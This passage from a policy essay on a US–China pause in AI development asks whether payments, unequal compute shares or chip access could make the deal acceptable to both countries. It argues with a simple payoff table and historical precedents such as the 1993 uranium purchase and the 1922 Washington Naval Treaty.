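Nobody is likely to pay either country enough to stop. Belfield mentions reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Even if Europe offered all of it to the United States, the sum would be a fraction of the value of the compute contracts Anthropic alone has signed. Contributors would also be tempted to wait for one another to pay.

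The United States has already paid a rival to reduce a dangerous stockpile. From 1993 to 2013, it bought reactor fuel that Russia had made from 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, also paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. But Russia badly needed money in the 1990s and had more warheads than it wanted. China and the United States don't badly need money, and neither has more AI computing capacity than it wants.

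Restraint by the other side could replace money, depending on how dangerous both sides think the race is. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing, and the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe would set each country back 100. A joint pause, during which both use existing AI, is worth 40 to each.

| Chance that the race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Value of a joint pause to each |
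|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 8 | 40 |
| 25% | 35 | −10 | 40 |

At a 25 percent risk, both countries prefer the pause, so neither needs a payment. At 10 percent, China still prefers it, but the United States would need a payment of at least 22 to agree. China would gain 32 from the pause, so it could pay that much and still benefit. This supports the reply by Plan A's author that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The United States would accept the pause without a payment only if it put the risk above about 22 percent.

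China could compensate the United States by accepting a smaller share of the permitted compute, though it is unlikely to pay in cash. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked similarly. It let Britain and the United States keep equal fleets of large warships and Japan three fifths as much, and the signatories scrapped dozens of ships without paying one another. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. An unequal limit on AI might fail in the same way if China caught up and no longer accepted the smaller share.

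The United States could also offer China access to AI chips if China needs persuading. MIRI's draft would normally allow members to sell one another AI chips, so by joining, China could buy chips that US export controls have restricted. The draft does not call this a payment, but it may be the largest one in any of the three proposals. It would cost the United States little money, and American chip makers would gain customers. But China might leave the agreement with more chips than it had when it joined, and the United States would then have to rely on the promise to surrender them.
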